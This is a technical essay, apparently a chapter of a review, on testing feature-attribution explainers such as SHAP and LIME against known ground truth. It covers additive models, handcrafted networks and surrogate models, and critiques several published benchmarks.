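All four methods agree on $x_1$, but no two agree on the other features. In the last row, the product starts at its average of 1. Raising $x_2$ first adds 1, and then raising $x_3$ adds 4. In the other order, $x_3$ adds 2 and $x_2$ adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 2 for $x_2$ and 3 for $x_3$. Changing the baseline can move all the credit from one feature to the other. With a baseline of $(0,2,0)$, $x_3$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 0, while with $(0,0,3)$, $x_2$ gets 6 and $x_3$ gets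 0.

The formula doesn't settle the matter either, because we can also write the product as $(x_2-1)(x_3-1)+x_2+x_3-1$. This gives the same predictions, but now $x_2$ and $x_3$ have terms of their own. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that effects can move freely between single-feature terms and interactions in this way. To fix this, it counts as interaction only what no smaller set of features can represent. At our input, this leaves 1 for $x_2$ alone, 2 for $x_3$ alone, 2 for the interaction and a constant of 1. The Shapley values in the last row of the table are each feature's own effect plus half the interaction. More generally, *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that Shapley values are always linear combinations of the terms in such a decomposition. Splitting the interaction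 equally is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't follow from the model.

In a trained model, the disagreement can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest on data about Titanic passengers and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 96.4% chance of survival. Their method fixes one feature at a time and records how the average prediction changes. When the order is sex, class, age, second class lowers his chance by 6.6 percentage points and his age raises it by 81.2. When the order is sex, age, class, his age adds only 26.6 points and second class adds 48. Age and class together add 74.6 points in both orders. The pair's total varies much less than either share, but it can still change. When Gosiewska and Biecek let their algorithm treat age and class as one unit,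 the pair received 53.5 points, presumably because it now came before sex. So sex also interacts with the other two features, and the features in this forest don't divide into groups that don't interact with each other.

Gosiewska and Biecek also looked for interactions in 5,600 explanations of models trained on 28 datasets. They say that about 71% of the explanations contained one, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036, or 36%. For random forests alone, the share was about half. Their method flagged interactions in 15% of the explanations of boosted trees with a single split each, although such models cannot contain any. They attribute this to correlations in the data.

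### Grading a whole term at a time

Carmichael and Scheirer avoid dividing up interactions. They set out their approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) and a shorter version in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023). They use models of the form

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j})=\sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j,$$

where $D_j$ is the set of features in term $j$ and $C_j$ is the amount the term adds to the output. A term can be any function, however complicated, that does not itself split into a sum. The ground truth is the list of terms and their contributions. For $x_1+x_2x_3$ at $(1,2,3)$, it is 1 for the set {1} and 6 for the set {2, 3}.

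An explainer such as SHAP returns one score per feature, so its list doesn't line up with this one. Carmichael and Scheirer align the two with an algorithm called MatchEffects:

1. Write the model's terms on the left and the explainer's scores on the right.
2. Draw a line between any two that have a feature in common.
3. Collect everything connected by lines, directly or through other items, into a group.
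4. In each group, compare the sum of the explainer's scores with the sum of the model's terms. If both sides of a group contain exactly the same sets of features, compare them one by one instead.

In the example, the explainer's score for $x_1$ is compared with 1, and its scores for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are added up and compared with 6. The distance between the two lists of group totals, Euclidean or cosine, is the explainer's error. (Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so 0 is perfect, 1 means unrelated directions and 2 means opposite ones.)

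The scores also need converting to the same scale. LIME returns slopes for standardised features, so Carmichael and Scheirer divide each slope by the feature's standard deviation and multiply it by the feature's value. SHAP's scores are relative to the average prediction, so they add the average of the true terms in each group back to SHAP's total. In the example, SHAP's 2 and 3 sum to 5, and adding the product's average of 1 gives the correct 6. This conversion removes the mismatched baseline that made the scores for linear models hard to interpret.

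### Errors that grouping forgives

An explanation that gives $x_2$ a score of 100 and $x_3$ a score of −94 also passes, because the two add up to 6. It would badly mislead readers about the model. Carmichael and Scheirer allow this because they treat each term as atomic. The model computes one number for the pair, so there is no true share for $x_2$ to compare with an explainer's score. They also argue that requiring one-to-one matches would exclude partly correct explanations from the comparison. Another advantage of grouping is that rewriting the product with extra terms for $x_2$ and $x_3$ changes the group's total only by a constant.

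The alternative is to choose a definition. *XAI-Units* (2025), another benchmark, includes a model in which a 0-or-1 switch decides the weight of a second feature, and it defines each feature's true score as the change in output when that feature is reset to zero. Suppose the weight is 2 with the switch off and 5 with it on. If the switch is on and the feature equals 3, the output is 15. Resetting only the switch lowers the output by 9, and resetting only the feature lowers it by 15. This definition gives every feature a true score, but the scores add up to 24, and an explainer that splits the 15 between the features in some other sensible way fails the test.

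Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that an explainer could exploit their procedure by attributing the whole output to all the features at once, which would get a perfect but useless score. They therefore also report MaIoU, which measures how closely the matched sets resemble each other. For each line between two sets, they divide the number of features the sets share by the number of features in either, then average these ratios within each group and across groups. For $x_1+x_2x_3$, the first group scores 1 and the second scores ½, so MaIoU is 0.75.

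This is only a partial safeguard because MaIoU depends on which features are in each set, not on their scores, so (100, −94) and (3, 3) both get 0.75. MaIoU also does not detect chains. In $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_4+\dots+x_{99}x_{100}$, each term shares a feature with the next, so MatchEffects puts all 100 features in one group and checks only their total. But every line joins a pair to one of its members, so MaIoU is 0.5, the same as for fifty separate pairs that are each checked separately.

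Grouping has a bigger effect on SHAP. KernelSHAP fills in missing features with values from background data, regardless of the features it keeps, so a term's contribution goes only to the features in the term, and their Shapley values add up to the term's value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer then add the average back. Exact Shapley values would therefore get a perfect score on every model in the study, no matter how many interactions it contained. Any error they find in SHAP comes from estimation, such as sampling too few combinations of features, so the test cannot show whether SHAP divides an interaction sensibly.

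LIME, by contrast, overstates the contribution of a product. Very close to $(1,2,3)$, the slopes for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 3 and 2. Multiplying them by the feature values gives 6 and 6, a total of 12, which is twice the true contribution. For a product of three features, the total would be three times the true contribution. LIME's linear model can still predict the output correctly because its intercept offsets the difference. The same doubling happens for $x^2$, which contains no interaction. LIME therefore scores lower partly because multiplying a slope by the feature value does not always give the feature's contribution.

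### Results on random formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas by combining features with multiplication, division, powers, logarithms and other operations. Each formula has between 2 and 1,024 features, up to 95% of which have no effect on the output. Each interaction involves two or three features, and a formula has at most half as many interactions as features. The feature values are independent random numbers between −1 and 1.

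The tests covered five explainers, mostly with default settings: LIME, KernelSHAP, PDP, MAPLE and SHAPR. PDP (partial dependence) fixes one feature and averages the model's output over the rest of the data. MAPLE uses a random forest to choose which data points count as neighbours, then fits a linear model to them. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features.

The error of all five grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. SHAP was the most accurate by both distances, while the order of LIME and MAPLE depended on the distance used. SHAPR did much worse than ordinary SHAP on interactions. These features are independent, so SHAPR had no dependence to account for and should have given nearly the same answers as SHAP. This looks like poor estimation too.

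However, the five explainers were not compared on the same formulas, because each failed on some. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. Some runs failed because the explainer changed the original input to one the formula couldn't accept, such as a negative number inside a logarithm. Some MAPLE and SHAPR runs ran out of memory or exceeded a two-week limit. LIME seems to improve as features are added, but Carmichael and Scheirer explain that the only formulas with many features it could handle were simple ones. The comparison therefore overstates LIME's performance, and perhaps SHAPR's.

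### Results on real data

They also trained two types of model on real data, choosing at random which features would share a term. One was the generalized additive model (GAM), in which each term is a smooth curve or surface. The other was a neural network that adds up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each term. The tasks were predicting house prices in Boston, reoffending by defendants in Florida (COMPAS) and repayment of home-equity loans (FICO), and recognising four handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 12 × 10 pixels. The table gives average cosine distances. Carmichael and Scheirer did not implement SHAPR for data with categorical features, so it has no scores on COMPAS or FICO.

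| Data | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston | Network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | Network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO | Network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
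| MNIST | Network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's results are close to perfect, but some of these models contain few interactions. SHAP's MaIoU on Boston is 0.979, exactly the value that 13 features with a term each and a single interacting pair would give. It is 0.971 on COMPAS and 0.659 on FICO. The digit network combines pixels in pairs, so its MaIoU is 0.5, and SHAP's results are also worst on this network. SHAP's least accurate explanation of the network gives some contributions the wrong sign.

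Carmichael and Scheirer also give SHAP and SHAPR an advantage over the other three explainers by adding back averages taken from the model's true terms. If a term averages 10 and varies by only 0.1 in either direction, an explainer that scored it zero would end up with 10 after the correction and look excellent. PDP is at a disadvantage because the average output with one feature fixed includes the averages of all the other terms, and Carmichael and Scheirer describe no correction for this. It would have been fairer to subtract the average from every true term and measure all five explainers from that baseline.

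The correction explains only part of SHAP's advantage. For the Boston network, Carmichael and Scheirer examined a feature derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town. They measured how far each explainer's curve was from the true one, relative to the spread of the true contributions. The error was 0.13 for SHAP, 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. A correct average alone could not have produced SHAP's low error. MAPLE failed to detect the effect at all, so it would have badly misled someone checking the network for racial bias.

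SHAPR's errors may be larger on real data partly because it defines importance differently from the ground truth. When features are correlated, SHAPR can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use but that carries information about one it does. This is defensible as a description of the data, but it counts as an error here because the ground truth describes the model.

Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no". They argue that we should not expect an explainer that fails on these models to succeed on ordinary networks, which contain more and larger interactions. This is a reasonable warning about LIME, MAPLE and PDP, allowing for the problems of conversion. A good score supports a much weaker conclusion, since Carmichael and Scheirer themselves say that the test can identify poor explainers but cannot prove that an explainer is faithful for all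 models.

### Ranking search results with additive networks

Additive networks can also rank search results. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues trained one on Yahoo search data, using 100 of the 700 available features. Each feature has its own small network, and the sum of the networks' outputs, or sub-scores, determines a document's rank. The model has no interactions, so the sub-scores can serve as the ground truth without grouping.

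They explained the documents that the model ranked second and tenth for 20 queries, and compared LIME and SHAP with explainers designed for ranking, including several LIME variants of their own. Rank-biased overlap compares two ordered lists, giving more weight to the top. The other measure, Overlap, is based on the share of features that two top-$K$ lists have in common, for every $K$. Higher is better for both. These are the results with 5,000 samples per explanation:

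| Explainer | Rank-biased overlap, 2nd | Overlap, 2nd | Rank-biased overlap, 10th | Overlap, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.19 | 1.93 | 0.20 | 1.93 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| SHAP | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.21 | 1.98 |
| Their best variant by Overlap | 0.21 | 2.46 | 0.23 | 2.31 |

LIME and SHAP do barely better than random scores. The scale of Overlap is unclear, since by the published definition random scores should get about 50 with 100 features. The values are therefore mainly useful for comparison with the random row. SHAP's results are also identical for every sample size from 500 to 5,000, so the setting may have had no effect on it.

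SHAP's failure here is surprising because it was nearly perfect on GAMs that did contain interactions. One difference is that Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues use the raw sub-scores without correcting for their averages. As with the applicant's year of birth, moving a constant from one small network to another changes no document's score, but it can make a feature look important for every document. The published lists of the features most often in the top ten are consistent with this possible explanation. Nine of the ten true features are the same for documents ranked second and tenth. For second-ranked documents, LIME, SHAP and two of the ranking explainers all list features 2, 20, 58 and 89, none of which is on the true list.

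However, constants can't fully explain why LIME and SHAP fail. One of the new LIME variants fits slopes to points sampled around the document. Constants don't affect these slopes, yet the variant's list contains only six of the ten true features. Subtracting each sub-score's average and repeating the comparison would show how much of the failure is due to constants.

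## Explaining classifiers and neural networks written by hand

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas and ran the explainers on them directly, without any training. Researchers can also make a classifier or a neural network without training, by choosing its rule or its weights themselves. The model then uses exactly the mechanism they intended, so a poor explanation cannot result from the model having learned something else. They still have to turn the mechanism into an importance score for each feature, and that step causes most of the trouble.

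### A random formula as a classifier

Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, proposed generating transparent classifiers for which the reason for every decision is available by design. Akhavan Rahnama describes his method for feature importance, called Seneca-RC, and teex, a Python library, contains a reimplementation. It works like this:

1. For each feature, choose at random either a function of that feature alone, such as $x_1^2$ or $\sin x_1$, or a combination with another feature, such as $x_1x_2$. Add the pieces together to get a formula $f(x)$.
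2. Draw random inputs from a bell curve.
3. Put an input in class 1 if $f(x)>0$ and in class 0 otherwise. The points where $f(x)=0$ are the decision boundary.
4. To explain an input $x$, find the nearest point $x^*$ on the boundary and take the derivative of $f$ with respect to each feature there. These derivatives are the true importances.

It makes sense to go to the boundary because a small change in the input doesn't change a yes-or-no classifier's output unless the input is right on the boundary. The classifier's own derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere else.

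Suppose the bank refuses anyone for whom $f=d^2-i$ is positive, where $d$ is debt and $i$ is income, both on a scale where zero is average. An applicant with a debt of 3 and an average income has $f=9$. Each boundary point has the form $(a,a^2)$, and its squared distance from the applicant is $(a-3)^2+a^4$. This is smallest at $a=1$, so the nearest boundary point is $(1,1)$, where the derivatives are 2 for debt and −1 for income. At the applicant's own position they are 6 and −1, and the additive scores from the linear models would be 9 and 0.

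Subtracting $(2,-1)$ from her position $(3,0)$ gives $(1,1)$, the nearest boundary point. The shortest line from a point to a smooth boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, and so does the gradient, so Guidotti's importances are always proportional to the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Here, that change is lowering her debt by 2 and raising her income by 1. This is useful to tell a refused applicant, but it is not what SHAP measures. The smallest change also depends on the units, because rescaling income changes which boundary point is nearest.

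If the formula is linear, its derivative is the same at every point, so every input has the same true importances. For $f=2x_0-x_1$, they are $(2,-1)$. Akhavan Rahnama uses this formula as an example and gives the true importances as $(1,-1)$, which have the right signs but don't show that $x_0$ has twice the effect of $x_1$. He objects to these constant scores, as he does to the weights in OpenXAI, because he thinks a local ground truth should differ between inputs.

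Guidotti also proposed versions for explanations in the form of rules, for image saliency maps (which mark the important pixels) and for text.

### How a written ground truth can still be wrong

Knowing the formula doesn't guarantee that the published importances are right. After taking the derivatives, teex rescales them one feature at a time, so that the lowest value among the inputs being explained becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. The consequences are visible in teex's *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, which explains the same input three times, in groups of different sizes:

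| Inputs explained together | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model and the input are identical in all three rows, yet the true importance of feature d changes sign. According to the documentation, a 1 marks the input for which a feature matters most in the dataset. Such scores can be compared between inputs but not between features, and an explainer is supposed to rank features. The problem would be worst for a linear formula. Its derivatives are constant, so rescaling should turn them all into 1, as it does for an input explained on its own. For $2x_0-x_1$, the stated truth would be $(1,1)$, which has the wrong sign for $x_1$.

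The code in teex has a second problem. It produces probabilities by mapping the formula's value into the range from 0 to 1, but it sets the scale from the values of the features instead of the values of the formula. Seven of the ten probabilities in the worked example come out as exactly 0 or 1. When an explainer slightly changes one of those seven inputs, the probability may not change at all, even though the stated importances are not zero. These faults are in one reimplementation, and Guidotti's own code may not share them, but anyone who uses a written classifier has to check the code that generates it.

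### The same formula with and without training

Surveys disagree about what kind of test this is. Akhavan Rahnama classifies it as a synthetic-data test and says it suffers from the blame problem, while *XAI-Units* likens it to its own handcrafted networks. They refer to different ways of using the formula.

One can run LIME on the formula itself or on a neural network trained on inputs that the formula has labeled. The second approach brings back the blame problem. Guidotti's abstract describes the first approach, and according to teex, he did not conceive the method as a way to generate data, although the library uses it for that. Akhavan Rahnama took the second approach in his own example, sampling 1,000 noisy inputs from $2x_0-x_1$ and training a logistic regression on them.

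*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) uses the Seneca benchmarks, which supply a function that explainers can query directly. It also uses three other synthetic datasets that supply no such function, so the experimenters had to fit ensembles of decision trees to have models to explain.

Akhavan Rahnama's account of the method describes a hybrid version, which takes the nearest boundary point from the model being explained but the derivative from the generating formula. This makes no difference if the model and the formula are the same. If the model was trained, the result is the formula's slope at a point on the model's boundary, which isn't the true importance for either.

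### A network that counts coloured pixels

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to neural networks. They began with a small experiment to show why designing the data is not enough. They trained a network on two images, one for each class. Each image had a large shape in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. Both shapes differed between the classes, so a tester might have counted both as ground truth. The network classified the two images perfectly. When they split the images to test each shape separately, it was still perfect on the edge shapes but got 50% on the central ones, no better than guessing. Its perfect accuracy on the full images therefore didn't show which shape it used, although two images are an extreme case because they give a network no reason to use both shapes.

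So they set the weights themselves. Their main network receives an image with four patches of different colours on a dark grey background and reports which colour covers the most pixels. It consists of ordinary network parts, mainly the function $\text{ReLU}(z)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. To recognise a whole number $N$, the network computes

$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr),\qquad I_N(x)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\bigr).$$

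$I_{>i}$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. If $N$ is 127, an input of 127 is greater than 126 but not greater than 127, so $I_N$ is 1. For 128 both parts are 1 and cancel. A pixel's colour consists of three such numbers, for red, green and blue, and the network detects the colour $(R,G,B)$ with

$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\bigr),$$

which is 1 only if all three match. Further layers add up the detected pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the four totals into probabilities that sum to one.

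The expected attribution is +1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other three colours, and 0 for the background. Zhang and colleagues score an explainer by its precision (the share of its total attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and its recall (how much of the true importance it recovers). They combine the two into an F1 score and treat 0.5 as the pass mark.

The network is also meant to behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, as trained networks do. Any colour other than the four patch colours and the background activates extra channels with random connections to the later layers. Pure black, $(0,0,0)$, activates them, although it looks almost the same as the background, $(20,20,20)$.

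| Explainer | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Black baseline | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients | Background colour as baseline | Passes |
| Occlusion | Black baseline | Fails |
| Occlusion | Background colour as baseline | Passes |
| LIME | Regions from Felzenszwalb's algorithm | Fails |
| LIME | Regions from Quickshift | Passes, but would fail at 0.6 |
| LIME | Regions from SAM | Passes, even at 0.6 |
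| DeepSHAP | Ignoring signs | Passes |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels only | Fails |

Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the change in output. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with the correct baseline every background pixel gets a score of zero. With a black baseline, the background gets random positive and negative scores. LIME gives all the pixels in a region the same score, so it can't be more precise than the algorithm that draws the regions. In all of these cases the result depended on the setting, and the correct baseline for a real network is unknown.

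DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, finds the relevant pixels but often gets their signs wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is not effective at determining the direction of a contribution. But they ran it with the black baseline, which also makes Integrated Gradients fail, so the wrong signs may come from the baseline rather than from DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP is among the best explainers on their simpler network, which counts white pixels on a background that is actually black. However, that network has no negative pixels, so this result doesn't show whether the baseline caused the wrong signs.

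The expected attributions are also less exact than the network. Zhang and colleagues give pixels of every patch colour attributions of the same size, because adding a pixel raises its colour's total by one. But the network outputs a probability, and pixels of different colours can change it by different amounts. If a tiny image has 12, 10, 9 and 5 pixels of the four colours, the probability of the most common colour is 84.3%. Removing one pixel of the second most common colour raises that probability by 6.6 percentage points, while removing one of the least common colour raises it by 0.04 points. The ground truth is −1 for both pixels. An explainer that reported the real difference between them would lose recall, so the design establishes which pixels matter and in which direction, but not how much.

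Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check insertion and deletion tests. They ranked eight explainers by F1 score on the positive pixels and compared this ranking with those from the two tests. The rank correlation was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion with the unpredictable behaviour switched on, and 0.42 and 0.61 with it switched off. This supports the suspicion that such tests go wrong because they feed the network unfamiliar images, though insertion does poorly even without that problem. The agreement may be worse than reported, because the ranks they print for the network with the behaviour switched on give correlations of −0.36 and −0.19 by the usual formula.

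### One behaviour at a time

*XAI-Units* is named after unit tests, which programmers use to check one small part of a program at a time. Each of its tests for tabular data pairs a data generator with a small handcrafted network that shows a single kind of behaviour. *XAI-Units* argues that ground truth from synthetic data can be trusted only when the data is paired with such a network. For instance, OpenXAI includes a proof that the importances stated for its synthetic clusters hold for the most accurate possible model. But a trained model is rarely that accurate, and equally accurate models can use different features.

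The argument is correct for importances that come from the data. But "only" is too strong, because a trained logistic regression also has readable weights. When a network is written by hand, we know what it computes, but we still have to decide what importance means, as the package's test for interactions shows.

That test is the one with the 0-or-1 switch. In one *XAI-Units* example, the switch is whether a client is young or old, and it sets how much her salary counts towards a credit score. With the same numbers as before, salary has a weight of 2 for young clients and 5 for old ones, so an old client with a salary of 3 has an output of 15. Resetting each feature separately would give 15 for salary and 9 for age, but the appendix resets them in sequence. Resetting salary first takes the output from 15 to 0, and resetting age then changes nothing, so the ground truth is 15 for salary and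 0 for age.

Under the test, an explanation that omits the client's age counts as fully correct, although changing her from old to young would cut her score from 15 to 6. The exact Shapley values with a zero baseline, 10.5 for salary and 4.5 for age, count as wrong.

A second test uses features that cancel others. A normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but it means little if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Suppose the temperature would lower the risk score by 3 and the drug cancels this completely, leaving an output of 0. For this test, the method in the appendix resets the features in the opposite order. Removing the drug first changes the output from 0 to −3, so the drug's true score is +3 and the temperature's is −3.

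But a drug that cancels a temperature reading is also a switch, because it changes the reading's weight to zero. Under the order used in the salary test, both true scores would be 0. The same function and input therefore have different ground truths in the two tests.

This choice affects which explainers pass. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better. Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT measures contributions relative to a baseline, but it propagates differences from that baseline back through the network layer by layer.

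| Explainer | Switch, handcrafted | Cancelling, handcrafted | Cancelling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

The gradient-based methods are perfect on the switch but do much worse on cancelling features. According to *XAI-Units*, the conflict pushes the gradients inside the handcrafted network to zero, so these methods give both features a score of zero. In the example, zero is wrong under the order used for cancelling features but right under the order used for the switch. *XAI-Units* attributes the errors of LIME and KernelSHAP to their linear surrogates, which fit nonlinear models badly. This may explain part of the errors, but exact Shapley values also fail the switch test.

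Another test, for "pertinent negatives", seems unable to detect the fault it was built for. A value of zero can be highly informative, and *XAI-Units* gives the example of a heart rate of zero. It says that explainers should give such a feature a nonzero score. But its appendix defines the true score as the change in output when the feature is reset to zero, which is 0 for a feature that is already zero.

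The package is most useful when the correct answer is undisputed. In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so these features don't affect the probabilities and their importance should be zero. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular library of explainers, had an average error of 62.9. Since the network was certainly ignoring those features, the fault had to be in the explainer. *XAI-Units* traced it to a normalisation step. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend applying this step to the scores before the softmax, but Captum applied it to the probabilities. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On a trained network, the same faulty code had an error of only 0.002, so a tester who used only trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

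### What training adds

The main objection to all these tests is that people use explainers on trained networks, not handwritten ones. A person who writes a network gives each part one function, whereas training spreads a computation over many neurons, mixes several computations in the same neurons and leaves behind weights with no clear purpose.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. The obvious way to count pixels is with uniform weights. To make the network more like a trained one, they also built a version in which many weights are random and the rest compensate, so that the layers still produce an exact count. One of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small standard image classifier.

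They can also reply that people usually present an explainer as suitable for any model of a certain type, such as any image network. If it fails on one network of that type, however artificial, that refutes the claim. Passing on one network proves nothing about others, as Zhang and colleagues say. The reply works against general claims, but a bank that wants to explain one trained network may not care about a failure that only occurs in networks nobody would train.

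The results for cancelling features show that such failures exist. Integrated Gradients has about three times the error of Shapley value sampling on the handcrafted network, but is slightly more accurate on the trained one. *XAI-Units* suggests that training distributes the conflict over many neurons, so fewer of the gradients vanish. If this is right, the handcrafted network exaggerated the weakness of gradient methods. But the trained network had not learned the task perfectly, and its errors affect the last column of the table and cannot be separated from the explainers' errors. Its results are therefore less certain, although it is the more realistic model.

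Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the tabular tests in *XAI-Units* cover handcrafted transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, builds them by translating a short program, such as one that counts how often each word occurs, into transformer weights. InterpBench, published by Gupta and colleagues in 2024, is meant to address the objection about training. Its transformers are trained to make chosen components carry out chosen steps of a known program, so their weights look more like those of ordinary networks. In both cases, the role of each internal component is known, which is the right ground truth for methods that try to find out which parts of a network do what. This ground truth doesn't include how much each input word contributed to an output. Measuring that would again require choosing a baseline and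 a rule for dividing the credit.

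## Replacing the black box with an interpretable model fitted to it

A surrogate is closer than a handwritten network to the model people want explained, because it is fitted to that model's outputs. The bank can run its network on thousands of past applications, record the risk scores, and fit an additive model to those scores instead of to the repayment records. If the fit is good, the additive model is readable and gives nearly the same scores as the network.

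Researchers can get a ground truth from this surrogate in two ways. They can run LIME or SHAP on the network and grade the results against the surrogate's importances, as if those were the network's own. Or they can replace the network with the surrogate, relabel the real applications with the surrogate's scores, run LIME and SHAP on it, and take the true importances from its formula. The second method gives an exact ground truth, as it would for any readable model, but only for the surrogate. The bank would much prefer the first, since it was the network that refused the applicant. But the first works only if a model that gives the same answers as the network also uses the features in the same way.

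### Same answers, different features

Suppose the network's output is $f=x_1$, the applicant's income this year, and the surrogate is $g=x_2$, her income last year. Both features are standardised and their correlation is 0.99. The average squared difference between the two models is $2-2(0.99)=0.02$, and the variance of $f$ is 1, so the surrogate reproduces 98% of the variation in the network's output ($R^2=0.98$). This agreement is called the surrogate's fidelity.

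For an applicant with $x_1=1.2$ and $x_2=1.0$, the importances are (1.2, 0) for the network and (0, 1.0) for the surrogate. In the first kind of test, an explainer that described the network perfectly would get a cosine similarity of zero. In the second kind, the explainer is applied to $g$, so (0, 1.0) is the right answer and the correlation causes no problem.

More applications wouldn't reveal the difference between $f$ and $g$, because the two incomes would be just as correlated in the new ones. Changing one income alone would reveal it, since raising $x_1$ by 1 raises $f$ by 1 and doesn't change $g$. But the gap between the two incomes has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so this change shifts the gap by about seven standard deviations and creates a very unusual applicant. A real network's output for such an applicant might be as unreliable as its output for a photograph with part of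 the image removed.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a black box while using a different feature. Their proof uses two features that are always equal. They also fitted three surrogates to a rule-based model that predicts whether defendants released on bail will flee or reoffend. The surrogates agreed with the model on 97.3%, 98.9% and 98.2% of test cases. The model used race and gender, but the first and third surrogates used neither.

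Fidelity is also an average, so it can hide errors that matter a lot to a few people. Suppose the network adds 5 to the score of anyone who has been bankrupt, which is one applicant in a thousand, and the rest of the score has a variance of 1. A surrogate that ignores bankruptcy but matches the rest of the score still has an $R^2$ of about 0.976. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a related problem in regression tasks, where linear surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the target less well than the network did, and sometimes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

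Fitting the surrogate to a small region helps with fidelity. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a surrogate covering less of the data can be simpler for the same fidelity. A smaller region doesn't help separate the effects of the two incomes if they are also correlated within it.

"Fidelity" has more than one meaning, which causes part of the confusion. *s-LIME* (2022) uses it for the $R^2$ of the predictions, but also for agreement with a gold-standard set of important features where one exists. Only the second meaning concerns feature importance, and it requires a gold-standard set, which nobody has for a black box. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes "internal fidelity", which compares the SHAP values of the surrogate with those of the black box. This check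 is stricter, but it can't establish a ground truth for evaluating SHAP because it relies on SHAP being right.

### Distilling a network into curves

The most thorough work on additive surrogates is by Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, which they later revised as *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", here a neural network $F$. The student is a constant plus one curve per feature, and training chooses the curves that minimise

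$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(F(x^j)-h_0-\sum_i h_i(x_i^j)\Bigr)^2$$

over $n$ inputs. The curves are either splines or averages of many small trees. To explain one prediction, one reads off the height of each curve at the input's value.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on a formula with no interactions, the sum of curves in eight features, and added two features that have no effect. They trained a large and a small network on 50,000 samples. The root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.14 for the large network and 0.48 for the small one. An additive model trained directly on the data had an error of 0.02, so this kind of model can fit the true curves. Tan and colleagues conclude that where a student's curve differs from the true one, the difference comes from the network. The curves of the student fitted to the small network were indeed further from the true ones.

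They also checked the students against the networks. On inputs where the large network's student was visibly wrong about the formula, the network's error was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall. On inputs where the small network's student was right, the network's error was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall. Both differences are small, but they go in the predicted direction, and the check could have failed. The large network's student predicted the data slightly better than the network did, with an error of 0.12 against 0.14. Presumably it left out interactions that the network had learned by mistake, and so describes the network less completely.

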